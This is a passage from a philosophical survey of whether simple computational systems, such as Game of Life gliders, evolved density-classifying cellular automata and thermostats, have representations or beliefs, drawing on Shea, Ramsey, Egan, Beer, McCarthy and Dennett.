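Shea still makes content depend on history, though a short history can be enough. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it once Swampman starts to learn from his successes and failures. Landau and Keren find this reply useful for artificial systems, which have a training history but no biological ancestors.

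If stray radiation happened to write the Detector's program into a computer's memory, the program would raise its flag and halt the run in exactly the same frames as the original. On a historical theory, the flag would be neither right nor wrong about the sixth cell until somebody found the program and kept it to protect data. This is easier to accept than the same conclusion about Swampman, who would apparently see red and feel pain. The practical drawback is that nobody could tell what a program's states represent without knowing how it was designed, trained or chosen.

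### Representations and switches

So far the question has mostly been which content a state has. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey thinks that cognitive scientists have been too quick to assume that the states they study have any content. His *job description challenge*, as Ward (2026) explains it, is to explain what makes a physical state function as a representation, which is a separate question from what follows once it does.

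His main target is what he calls the *receptor notion*. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* describes it as the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Scientists use it to find representations in brain cells that respond to edges, in the cells frogs use to detect flies, and even in the Venus flytrap.

The flag looks like a receptor. An engineer could replace it with a wire from the matching routine to the halting routine, so that a match would send current through the wire and stop the run. Saying that the current represents a glider adds nothing to this explanation, just as talk of representation adds nothing to an explanation of how a light switch turns on a lamp. Having a function is not enough to make the wire's current a representation, because the wire to the lamp has a function too. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, summarises Ramsey's view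 that many so-called representations are closer to receptors or causal go-betweens.

The flag could equally be a report or an order to halt. Millikan allows for states that are both at once, but Ward argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The flag always leads to halting, so it would fail this test. It would be less like a wire if several routines read it and did different things, for example if one saved a copy of the grid and another placed an eater.

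Ramsey does think some states pass. According to a review of *Representation Reconsidered*, he accepts the internal models in many classical computer programs because treating their parts as representations explains how the program solves its problem. The Simulator could be such a model. Suppose researchers copy the other machine's grid into it, run it 40 generations ahead, and halt the other machine if the forecast shows a glider reaching the data. Each bit in the Simulator then stands in for a cell in the other machine's grid, and a wrong bit can spoil the forecast. To explain why the forecasts succeed, we have to mention that the bits correspond to those cells. When the Simulator runs on its own, it isn't modeling another grid.

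Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* defends counting receptors as representations. It argues that scientists call a receptor a representation only when they construe the system it belongs to as an organism, which is why they do not see representations in every switch. This may describe scientific practice well, but it would make the flag's status depend on whether someone thinks of the Detector as a simple creature or as a circuit.

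### Tasks, correspondences and glosses

Shea's theory covers both the Detector and the forecasting Simulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for three features:

- **A robust outcome.** The system brings about some result in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
- **A stabilised outcome.** Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival explains why it brings that result about. Deliberate design can also do.
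- **An exploitable relation.** Internal states correlate with things in the environment, or the relations among the states mirror relations among those things, and the system brings about the result by making use of this.

Shea calls an outcome with the first two features a *task function*. The Detector's task is to halt the run before a glider reaches the data, and the program exploits the correlation between the flag and gliders. The forecasting Simulator exploits a structural correspondence, because its bits affect their neighbours just as cells on the other machine do. Shea's account doesn't require a separate consumer, so it suits systems whose parts are too interconnected to divide into senders and receivers.

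The Detector barely meets the robustness condition, if at all. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature changes and light meets the condition, but one that responds only to temperature changes does not. The Detector responds to sixteen shapes in many places, and it is debatable whether these count as many inputs or one. There would be a stronger case that a version meets the condition if it also checked whether the pattern had moved after four generations.

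Critics think these conditions are too weak, since many plants and bacteria seem to meet them. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects to functional theories in general, arguing that calling such states representations adds nothing to the biological explanation. One compromise is to require *constancy mechanisms*, like those that let people see a departing car as staying the same size while its image on the retina shrinks. The Detector has at most a crude constancy mechanism, in that its flag takes the same value for all sixteen forms.

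Frances Egan, another critic of Shea, doubts that everyday contents belong in the explanation at all. In her view, a computational theory says which mathematical function a mechanism computes, and this is a real feature of the mechanism in any surroundings. For the Detector, the function is:

f(x) = 1 if some three-by-three patch of frame x matches one of the sixteen forms, and 0 otherwise

"There is a glider" is a *gloss*, which the theorist adds to connect the mathematics with the task people want explained. Suppose someone uses the same program on scanned text, where the five dots are part of a letter. It still computes f, but the gloss no longer fits. The program also computes f correctly on the glider with the sixth cell, so the flag is mistaken only under the gloss.

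This view's weak point is that f alone does not explain why halting protects the data. We also have to know that matches on this grid often coincide with gliders, and that gliders destroy what they hit. Egan can accept both facts and still deny that they give the flag a content of its own. Egan and Shea then disagree about whether those facts make the content real or only make the gloss useful. Egan's mathematical function also depends on an interpretation map, because someone who reads the Simulator's 0s as "on" gets a different rule. The checks on maps therefore have to come first, although here they leave only a choice of labels.

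The table below applies the criteria to a glider on the Display's own screen, one in the Simulator's own grid, and one on the machine the Detector watches. It assumes gliders occur in 1% of frames in each case.

| Criterion | Display | Simulator | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with gliders | 0.081 bits a frame | 0.081 bits a frame | 0.048 bits a frame |
| Dretske's strict information that there is a glider | yes, because the lit squares are the glider | yes, because the five 1s are the glider | no, the probability is 0.32 |
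| A function of carrying that information | only if people give it one | only if it copies another grid | yes if a designer gave it one; otherwise only if a raised flag once guaranteed a glider |
| Millikan's consumer, which needs there to be a glider | only people who watch for gliders | none, because the update routine works the same on any grid | the halting routine |
| Ramsey's job description | no | only as a model of another grid | no, the flag is a switch |
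| Shea's task function and exploited relation | no | only as a model of another grid | yes, if its outcome is robust enough |
| Egan's mathematical function | none in the screen | the Life rule, with "glider" as a gloss | f, with "glider" as a gloss |

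## Applying the tests to cellular automata

The Display and the Simulator fail most of these criteria because a glider crossing an empty grid has no task to perform. Researchers have studied two cases in which patterns do more. In one, artificial evolution selected automata to compute a fact about their own starting state. In the other, a glider collides with other cells that are on and sometimes survives.

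### Finding the majority

The evolved automata face the *density classification task*, in which a single row of cells, joined at the ends to make a ring, has to settle to all on if most cells start on, and to all off if most start off. An ordinary program would count the on cells, but here each cell reacts only to itself and the three cells on either side, and there is nowhere to keep a count. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, first tried the obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority state of those seven. It never succeeded, because solid blocks of on and off cells formed and the borders between them stopped moving.

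Seven cells have 128 possible arrangements, so a rule is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. Crutchfield and colleagues searched them with a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure modelled on natural selection. It began with 100 random rules and tested each on 100 rings of 149 cells, allowing 298 steps for an answer. It then kept the best 20 and bred 80 new rules by joining part of one list to the rest of another and occasionally flipping bits. They did 300 runs of 100 generations each.

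In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer to almost every ring. In 280, they looked for a block of about seven or eight cells in one state, spread that state if they found one, and otherwise gave the opposite answer. Only nine runs produced rules that used moving boundaries. The researchers then tested the rules on harder cases, setting each cell by a coin toss so that nearly every ring was close to half on:

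| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Spreading blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Moving boundaries, equal speeds | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Moving boundaries, unequal speeds | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

Spreading blocks works badly on long rings because a block of seven is likely to appear somewhere by chance, whichever state is in the majority. When Crutchfield and colleagues wrote, the best known rules scored about 85% on rings of 149 cells.

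No rule of this kind can be perfect. Crutchfield and colleagues cite a proof that no two-state rule with a finite neighbourhood classifies rings of every length correctly. A short argument shows why:

1. A perfect rule can never change which state is in the majority. If it did, it would go on to give the right answer for the new majority, which is the wrong answer for the original ring.
2. When on cells are in the minority, they all have to disappear eventually. So there must be some ring, X, that has a minority of on cells and loses at least one of them in a single step.
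3. Make a longer ring out of many copies of X and one solid block of on cells, just long enough to put the on cells ahead by one.
4. In the next step, the copies of X lose on cells, while the block can change only near its ends. With enough copies, the on cells fall into the minority, which step 1 ruled out.

Two rules used one after the other can classify every ring correctly, but something outside the ring has to count the steps and switch from the first rule to the second.

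### How the boundaries compare regions

Under the equal-speed rule, the ring soon settles into solid stretches of on and off cells, depending on which state is more common locally. Where an on stretch has an off stretch to its right, the border between them stays still. Where an off stretch has an on stretch to its right, a checkerboard of alternating cells opens up between them, and each of its edges moves outward one cell per step. Crutchfield and colleagues call these borders and edges *particles*.

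Suppose that a ring has settled into a stretch of 85 on cells and a stretch of 64 off cells. One edge of the checkerboard crosses the off stretch and hits the fixed border after 64 steps. The other edge would need 85 steps to cross the on stretch, so the off stretch disappears first. The rule has thus compared the two lengths by comparing arrival times. The collision creates a new edge with on cells behind it. This edge travels at three cells per step and catches the remaining checkerboard edge after another 64 steps, which leaves the whole ring on.

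The unequal-speed rule can get this wrong. Crutchfield and colleagues show it settling into the same 85 on cells and 64 off cells. One edge crosses the on stretch in about 85 steps, but the edge in the off stretch takes about 103 because it gains on its border by only half a cell per step. The on stretch therefore disappears first, and the ring wrongly turns off.

Under the equal-speed rule, a border can also preserve the result of one comparison for use in a later one. Suppose 20 off cells are followed by 30 on cells, with a longer stretch of on cells to their left and a longer stretch of off cells to their right. After several collisions, a single fixed border remains, 20 cells to the right of where the two short stretches met. In general, the shift is 2(B − W) cells, where B and W are the lengths of the short on and off stretches, provided neither is more than twice as long as the other.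 The border's position therefore records which short stretch was longer and by how much.

### Whether the particles represent density

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computation in cellular automata as largely "in the eye of the beholder", because there is no tape to point to. Crutchfield and colleagues try to remove this dependence on the observer with a formal definition. A *domain* is a repeating pattern, such as all cells on or a checkerboard, that the rule always turns into the same kind of pattern. Particles are the localised boundaries between domains, so a program can find them by filtering out the domains.

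The particles can also be used to predict what the automaton will do. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, built models that keep only the particles, and these closely matched the automata's success rates. In the comparison by Crutchfield and colleagues, the model of the equal-speed rule predicts a success rate of 77.5%, the same as the measured rate. The model of one of that rule's ancestors is less accurate, predicting 74.7% against a measured 69.1%.

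It is harder to say what the particles represent. Crutchfield and colleagues say that one edge of the checkerboard carries the information that it borders a low-density region. If this means that the cells next to the edge are off now, it is true but trivial, because that kind of edge has off cells on one side by definition. The more interesting proposal is that the edge represents something about the ring's starting state, which no longer exists. For example, it might represent that most cells in a certain stretch began off.

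The researchers tested whether the automata used the checkerboard by changing their rules to stop it spreading. This did not hurt the performance of an ancestor from generation 8, where the checkerboard had already appeared, but it cut a generation 17 descendant's success rate on the hard cases from 59.5% to 54%. On a functional theory of content, the checkerboard represented nothing in generation 8, because the genetic algorithm had not kept it for any effect it had. By generation 17 it improved performance, and selection could preserve it for that reason.

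The particles can also be wrong. In one example, 48% of the cells started on, but after eight steps the stretches of on cells totalled 65 cells and the stretches of off cells only 44. The particles then compared the stretches correctly, and the ring gave the wrong answer. The particles were wrong if their content is which state was more common at the start, but not if it is which stretch is longer now. Millikan's theory favours the content about the start, because the genetic algorithm selected rules for classifying the starting ring correctly. In another example, 52% started on and the on stretches were still ahead after eight steps, by 65 cells to 61, but they were in the wrong places and got cut off. That failure came from how the collisions combined the local results.

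The case for representation is therefore stronger here than for the Detector's flag. Shea's conditions seem to hold, since the automaton gives the right answer for many rings, selection explains why it does so, and it works by exploiting the relation between arrival times and lengths. The automaton also partly meets Ramsey's challenge, because nobody can explain why the collisions usually give the right answer without mentioning that relation. The particles still do not carry information in Dretske's strict sense, because they guarantee nothing about the starting ring.

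### The demand for inert memory

*Syntactic Autonomy* had described the particles as a system of signs with its own grammar. Rocha and Hordijk (2005), in *Material Representations*, reach a less favourable verdict. They take DNA as their model of a representation and set three requirements:

- **Inert memory.** The structure's own physical behaviour hardly matters to the system that uses it. The system can store, copy and alter the structure without acting on its content.
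- **A construction code.** Some machinery uses the structure to build something active. The code is arbitrary, in that the same structures could have specified different products.
- **Self-organisation and selection.** The products organise themselves further, and selection favours structures whose products do well.

A gene meets all three tests. A cell can copy a gene without making the protein it specifies, and bacteria can use a human gene to make insulin. Rocha and Hordijk emphasise that the cell uses a gene to build a protein, and that the gene never stands in for the protein the way a map stands in for a coastline. They therefore reject the usual idea that a representation must substitute for something else.

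They think the particles meet the last two requirements. The genetic algorithm selects among rules, and the collisions act as a code that turns a set of particles into a final state. But the particles are not inert. What they produce depends on when they meet, which depends on their speeds and starting positions, whereas a number in a computer's memory stays the same however long the computer takes to fetch it. The automaton also cannot copy or rearrange particles without setting off the collisions that express their content.

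A harder task brought the automata closer to having memory. Rocha and Hordijk divided the ring into two halves and selected rules that turned every cell on only if both halves had a majority of on cells. This favours a rule that can hold one half's result until the other half's arrives. The best rule, which succeeded on 83.9% of rings with 149 cells, produced a new striped domain whose borders stayed still until a moving particle hit them. Rocha and Hordijk still do not count these borders as representations, because the collision that reads a border also destroys it, whereas separate machinery can read DNA and leave it intact.

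This seems too strict a test for memory. In the magnetic-core memory of early computers, reading a bit erased it, and the circuits had to write it back. Those machines could still keep a value for as long as necessary, which the striped domain cannot do after a collision. The stronger part of the objection is that the automaton cannot copy a result or use it twice.

The requirement for inert memory also excludes signals that count as representations under functional theories. A beaver's tail splash is brief and isn't stored, but on Millikan's theory it represents danger. Rocha and Hordijk acknowledge that their representations need not refer to anything outside the system. Their criteria describe something closer to a stored instruction than a report, and give no conditions under which it would be false.

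In these experiments, the genetic algorithm stores each rule as a string of 128 bits, which meets all three requirements, though it is outside the ring. The algorithm copies, cuts and joins these strings without running them, then builds automata from them and selects among the automata by their results. The experimenters supplied this arrangement, whereas Rocha and Hordijk want to see one emerge by itself. But even if it had emerged, the string would specify what each cell should do next rather than represent the density of any ring.

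### What a glider "knows"

The other case, the glider, involves no task and no genetic algorithm. In 2014 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer tested a glider against every possible arrangement of the cells immediately around it. He was applying ideas from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the parts that keep the network going. A living cell, for example, makes molecules whose reactions produce more of those molecules and hold the cell together. Beer treats the glider as a simple model of this because the states of its cells lead, through the Life rule, to the same arrangement again. He did not formally prove that gliders are autopoietic, but left that for later work.

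He counts the off neighbours of the five on cells as part of the glider, making 22 cells, because the on cells can produce the next phase only if all those neighbours are off. On this definition, turning on the sixth cell below the generation 0 glider destroys the glider immediately, before the pattern becomes a U, rather than disturbing it from outside. A Detector that checked all 22 cells would not have raised its flag.

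Another 24 cells surround these 22, and they have 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible arrangements. Beer's program tried each one on both of the glider's basic shapes, which he calls the *wedge* and the *rocket*, in an otherwise empty grid. Rotations and reflections of these two shapes cover all sixteen forms. A glider counted as surviving if any of the sixteen was there in the next generation. The surroundings destroyed the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. The rest fall into six classes, which Beer named by colour, according to the change they produce:

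| Class | Shape | Number of arrangements | What happens to the glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | wedge | 8,320 | continues as if alone |
| Grey | rocket | 15,456 | continues as if alone |
| Blue | wedge | 21,112 | keeps its direction but stays a wedge |
| Brown | wedge | 8,192 | reverses direction |
| Orange | wedge | 34,816 | reverses direction, with a different orientation from brown |
| Green | rocket | 7,040 | turns through a right angle |

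The Life rule explains the classes. For a brown change, for instance, one cell with three on neighbours inside the glider must stay off. A cell with exactly three on neighbours would turn on, so a particular cell outside the glider must be on to make a fourth. By similar reasoning, six other outside cells must be off, and another six can form only four patterns. The remaining eleven can each be on or off, so there are 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 possible arrangements.

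Maturana and Varela define a system's *cognitive domain* as the set of interactions it can undergo without losing its identity. In their sense, a system "knows" a feature of its surroundings if it changes in response to that feature and survives. Beer therefore says that a glider can distinguish six classes of surroundings and that other arrangements are unknowable to it. He admits that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

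This kind of knowledge is a matter of what the glider does and whether it lasts, so it doesn't require an internal representation. The surroundings disturb the glider rather than giving it a message to store or interpret, and its own structure helps determine the result. This is why a blue arrangement reorients a wedge but destroys a rocket. No part of the glider represents the surroundings or is used by another part as a representation of them.

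Beer also let the surroundings follow the Life rule after the first step, as they would in an ordinary run. A wedge survived 72,440 arrangements for one step, but only 4,458 of them for two steps and 2,241 for more than ten. The glider does carry information about its past, because anyone who knew its starting state could work out from its later state exactly which sequence of classes it had been through. But it carries this information in the same sense that tree rings do, and nothing in the grid uses it.

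The number of classes also depends on how finely the observer chooses to describe the glider. An outside observer can tell which way a glider is facing and whether it is the left-handed or right-handed version, but Beer points out that the glider cannot determine either. If the description leaves out direction and handedness, only the wedge and the rocket remain, and the six classes become four, because black, brown and orange all turn a wedge into a rocket. Each arrangement has the same effects under both descriptions.

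### Where the verdicts differ

Four features explain most of the disagreements:

| Pattern | Memory | Use | Error | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed border in the density automaton | holds a result until a collision destroys it | later comparisons depend on it | can be wrong about the starting ring | lasts until a collision |
| Stored 128-bit rule | can be copied and read repeatedly | builds an automaton | can be a poor rule, but reports nothing | none |
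| Disturbed glider | keeps a trace of past disturbances | nothing uses the trace | none | survives some disturbances |
| Detector's flag | keeps its value until the program changes it | halts the run | can be up when there is no glider | none |

Rocha and Hordijk disagree with the functional theorists about the border because of memory. Both sides can accept that the border affects the answer and that evolution selected the rule for giving right answers. That is enough for a functional theory, but Rocha and Hordijk also require something that the system can keep and copy without reacting to it. Their requirement would help to distinguish the density automaton from a Life robot that stores a record and reads it more than once. It is less useful for deciding whether a passing signal has any content.

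The stored rule meets Rocha and Hordijk's criteria for representation, but it can't be wrong about a ring's density, because it doesn't describe anything. On a functional theory, it could at most count as an instruction, which an automaton might fail to carry out.

Beer and the functional theorists differ over *self-maintenance*. Beer argues that even a glider has a simple point of view, because its organisation divides its surroundings into good ones, which it survives, and bad ones, which destroy it. But when a glider hits a block and breaks up, the outcome is bad without being an error, since none of the glider's states was false. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that mere survival does not even allow for better and worse. He thinks a system that makes sense of its surroundings must also regulate itself as it approaches the limits of what it can survive. Beer replies that a glider's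 present state affects which disturbances it can survive next, so some states are in effect better than others. This is true, but a glider does nothing to reach the better states.

The glider does not meet the conditions of Shea's theory, even though the theory allows a contribution to a system's own persistence to take the place of selection. The glider's new direction corresponds to the disturbance it has just been through, but it does not use this correspondence to survive the next one. If researchers sent gliders through a hidden part of the grid and worked out what was there from the direction in which they emerged, the researchers would be using the correspondence. The direction would then have a content that could be wrong, for example if a different obstacle had turned the glider the same way, but that content would be derived from the researchers.

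## Deciding whether a system that represents also believes

The Detector's flag may represent a glider without being a belief. Beliefs work together with other beliefs and with goals, so it is hard to assign a single belief to a machine without implying something about the rest. McCarthy therefore judges a complete proposal about what a machine believes in every state it can be in, rather than asking whether one state is a belief.

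### McCarthy's conditions

McCarthy proposes a *belief predicate*, B(s,p), which is true if the machine believes sentence p when in state s. Anyone who knows how a machine works can write one, if only as a list of states and sentences. The hard part is saying what makes one good. McCarthy thinks no general formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine directly, so he uses a second predicate, β(W,M,B), which is true if B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. A good account can include false beliefs, as long as we would expect the machine to have them.

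McCarthy does not assume that a machine stores the sentences an observer uses to describe its beliefs, so an English speaker can describe the beliefs of a dog or a thermostat in English.

His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The predicate gives it one of three beliefs, depending on its state: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that it is OK. The thermostat also gets the goal that the room should be OK. McCarthy has seven conditions for criticising such a proposal:

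| Condition on the set of beliefs | The thermostat |
|---|---|
| It contains the obvious consequences of its members | there is almost nothing to infer |
| It changes reasonably, through inference, observation or messages | every change comes from the temperature |
| It is as consistent as possible | only one of the three beliefs applies at a time |
| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | it calls for heat when it believes that the room is too cold |
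| It contains whatever the machine asserts, unless the machine is lying | it sends only commands |
| It contains beliefs about the machine's own knowledge, where these are appropriate | none |
| It is economical | no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo |

Economy can be stated precisely. A predicate B₁ is better than B₂ if it assigns only some of the beliefs that B₂ assigns but accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state. If a stone never changes or does anything, there is nothing to explain, so the predicate that gives it no beliefs is better than any other. This criterion is similar to Dennett's preference for shorter descriptions of a pattern.

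A stone in the sun is a harder case because it warms up, and someone could describe the warming as a new belief that the sun is out. Economy alone may not rule out this description. But the warm stone does nothing that serves a goal, so the description meets the condition about action poorly.

### What the thermostat's beliefs are good for

McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. He sees a modest benefit in ascribing them anyway, because it lets us describe many thermostats in the same way even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms.

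Ascribing beliefs to a system is more useful when something goes wrong. McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs, and another for the hot water. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the water, but a valve was stuck. Each explanation places the fault in a different part of the system. McCarthy's similar example is time-sharing systems, large programs that divide one computer among many users. If such a system will not run someone's program, perhaps it believes that he has used up his quota or that he has just had a turn. A programmer can often test these guesses without knowing much about the code.

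Searle thought it ridiculous to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces, he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy replied that it had three beliefs: that it was too hot, too cold, or just right. Searle (1980) argues more seriously in *Minds, brains, and programs* that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs must be false.

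McCarthy replied that he was not claiming that telephones and light switches have beliefs too. He said that ascribing a belief to a system is worthwhile only if it is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot.

Searle's argument cannot persuade anyone who uses "belief" as broadly as McCarthy does, because it starts by assuming that thermostats have no beliefs. But "belief" usually implies much more than a thermostat has. McCarthy says that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language and not of the thermostat. It also cannot reason about draughts. Ascribing beliefs to it is harmless as long as people don't draw the conclusions they would draw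 about a person.

### When good predicates disagree

Two predicates may both meet the conditions. McCarthy's rule is that a machine believes only what all the reasonably good predicates say it believes:

M believes p in state s if and only if B(s,p) is true for every reasonably good B.

He mentions a second predicate, which gives the thermostat one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be. This predicate would suit someone who suspects that the thermometer is faulty. Suppose the setting is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 18. The first predicate assigns "The room is too cold". The second assigns "The room is at 18 degrees" and "The room should be at 20 degrees", which together obviously imply that the room is too cold. If both predicates are good, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, but not that it is at 18 degrees.

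McCarthy expects serious conflicts to be rare and compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A solver guesses the cipher and checks whether it turns the message into sensible text. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. The letters QXZ could stand for "cat", "dog" or "sun", but a whole page normally has only one readable solution. He adds that if people's beliefs had radically different but equally good interpretations, we would notice ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could never resolve.

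A thermostat, like a very short cryptogram, can be interpreted in many ways. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition rules out some other job the machine could have been doing, until in practice only one interpretation fits.

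### Robots that live in Life

The Life robot is McCarthy's example of a machine with a much richer set of beliefs. In *Models of Epistemological Systems*, McCarthy (1977) proposed studying knowledge by imagining robots in an artificial universe and asking what they can discover about it, and when people outside it can say that a robot believes or intends something. In McCarthy's fuller 1979 version, several self-reproducing computers share a Life grid. Their programs make them study their world, communicate, and pursue goals, sometimes together and sometimes in competition.

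These robots have an advantage over human scientists because they can know the complete physics of their world, which is the Life rule. They can also know exactly how their world began, if each robot has a record of the starting grid. The record takes up cells in that grid, so it seems to need a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on. McCarthy avoids this regress by letting the robots read one strip of cells both as a description of the world and as a description of the strip itself.

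A robot can then simulate as much history as it has room to store, but it never catches up with the present. Dennett reports an estimate that a self-reproducing computer in Life would need about 10¹³ cells. If a robot updated one cell of its model in each generation, it would take 10¹³ generations to simulate a single generation of one rival. A cleverer method would not solve the problem in general, for a reason that McCarthy compares to the proof about Turing's halting problem:

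1. Suppose that some method could predict any Life pattern before the pattern reached the predicted state.
2. Someone could then build a robot that predicts its own next action and does something else.
3. The prediction would be wrong, so there is no such method.

Particular patterns, such as a lone glider, can still have an easily predictable future.

McCarthy then claims, though he says he has no idea how to prove it, that to succeed, a robot will need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots and predict that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. A designer could build in this psychology, or the robot could learn it from experience and teach it to others. The robot could also derive it from the Life rule and the starting grid, or do experimental "biology" to find out how robots are made. The Life rule alone would not be enough, because Life can imitate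 any other cellular automaton and so allows endlessly many kinds of robot.

This argument shows that robots cannot rely on physics alone, but they might have shortcuts that do not involve beliefs. For example, a robot could note that its rivals usually put an eater in front of an approaching glider. This rule would fail if a rival had no eaters left, had not detected the glider, or wanted it to arrive, and each exception would need another rule. A robot that ascribes beliefs and goals can handle all these cases in the same way. McCarthy's claim is therefore plausible, though a conjecture.

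McCarthy's claim is also about what an observer needs, since he says all his reasons for ascribing beliefs come from limits on what people can find out and calculate. That leaves open whether the beliefs would still be there for an observer without those limits.

### The intentional stance

Dennett thinks they would. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes a thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

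We start by assuming that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. We also start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lower that standard as necessary.

Dennett's chess-playing computer made of Life cells shows how much work this can save. Finding its next move with the Life rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Someone who recognised it as a Turing machine could follow its symbols instead. Someone who also knew that it was playing chess could look for a good move and work out which stream of gliders would encode it. This last method is quick, but its prediction may be wrong because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine before the game ends.

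For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great quantity with the intentional stance. Having a particular belief just means that the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour includes that belief. He sees no sharp boundary between people and simpler systems, and applies the stance to clams, chess programs and thermostats. He says it even works a little for lightning, since an electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another.

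Dennett does not count the lectern in his lecture room as a believer. We could predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. McCarthy's economy condition also excludes the lectern.

Dennett therefore calls belief objective, although people can recognise it only by using the intentional stance. They can choose whether to use the stance, but they can't decide whether its predictions come true.

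### An observer who needs only physics

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this view. Suppose that Martians could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps we are believers only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves. In Life, such a superior observer is easy to imagine, because anyone outside the grid with a fast enough computer could apply the Life rule and predict exactly what every robot would do.

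Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that many other movements, by many other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, the outside observer of Life could predict that a robot will place an eater. The observer could also rerun the grid to see what happens if the robot learns about the glider from another robot, or stores the record somewhere else. But without the idea of a belief about the glider, the observer would not know what these cases have in common.

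In another of Dennett's examples, a listener hears a woman on the telephone learn that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian using physics would have to calculate every near collision on the way and would find the listener's success baffling.

This is a good answer to Nozick, because the common pattern exists even if a Martian has no use for it. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, nevertheless reads Dennett as denying any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. On this reading, the only objective fact is how well the stance works for a particular observer. Dennett explicitly discourages this reading in his article. He thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a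 cleverer observer's.

### Two interpreters of one person

Two people can both use the intentional stance and still disagree. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. Suppose each makes 100 predictions about her. They agree on 86, of which 80 are right and 6 are wrong. They disagree on the other 14, and each is right about 7 of those, so each is right 87 times in total. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve. Each attributes their own failures to noise, even when the disagreement was over a matter of life and death.

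Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about whether Brown or Jones has described Ella's real beliefs. Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this makes the problem look too easy, because equivalent readings on the two scales describe the same weather, whereas Brown and Jones make different bets. Some interpretations are still wrong. If Brown can defend his only by supposing that Ella mistook bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, he should give it up.

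In his 1981 article, Dennett cited McCarthy's cryptogram with approval and called the problem negligible in practice for human beings. Ella's case shows that such conflicts can remain even after a long record of successful predictions, because both interpreters allow for some errors, but it does not show that they are common.

If one of two good interpretations of Ella includes a belief and the other leaves it out, then under McCarthy's rule she does not have that belief. Dennett would say that there is no fact of the matter. McCarthy's rule helps avoid rash claims, but here it treats a tie between the two interpretations as a definite "no", which the evidence does not support.

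### How much the inside matters

McCarthy and Dennett have similar reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines, but they disagree about internal structure. McCarthy assigns beliefs to a machine's states, and wants a predicate to account for changes in those states as well as for behaviour. He rejects purely behavioural definitions because one mental state can prevent another from showing. For example, someone might think that you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also imagines a strict behaviourist trying to understand a computer by defining each of its features in terms of behaviour. The behaviourist would get nowhere, but someone who supposed that the computer had a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control unit could make and test predictions.

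Dennett begins with behaviour. Once the intentional stance works for a system, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and a state can count as one only because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. McCarthy thinks that Dennett credits chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None of them could represent the idea that Black has a backward pawn that White may be able to exploit. McCarthy also distinguishes using a law of logic from believing it, since believing it requires a language for talking about sentences.

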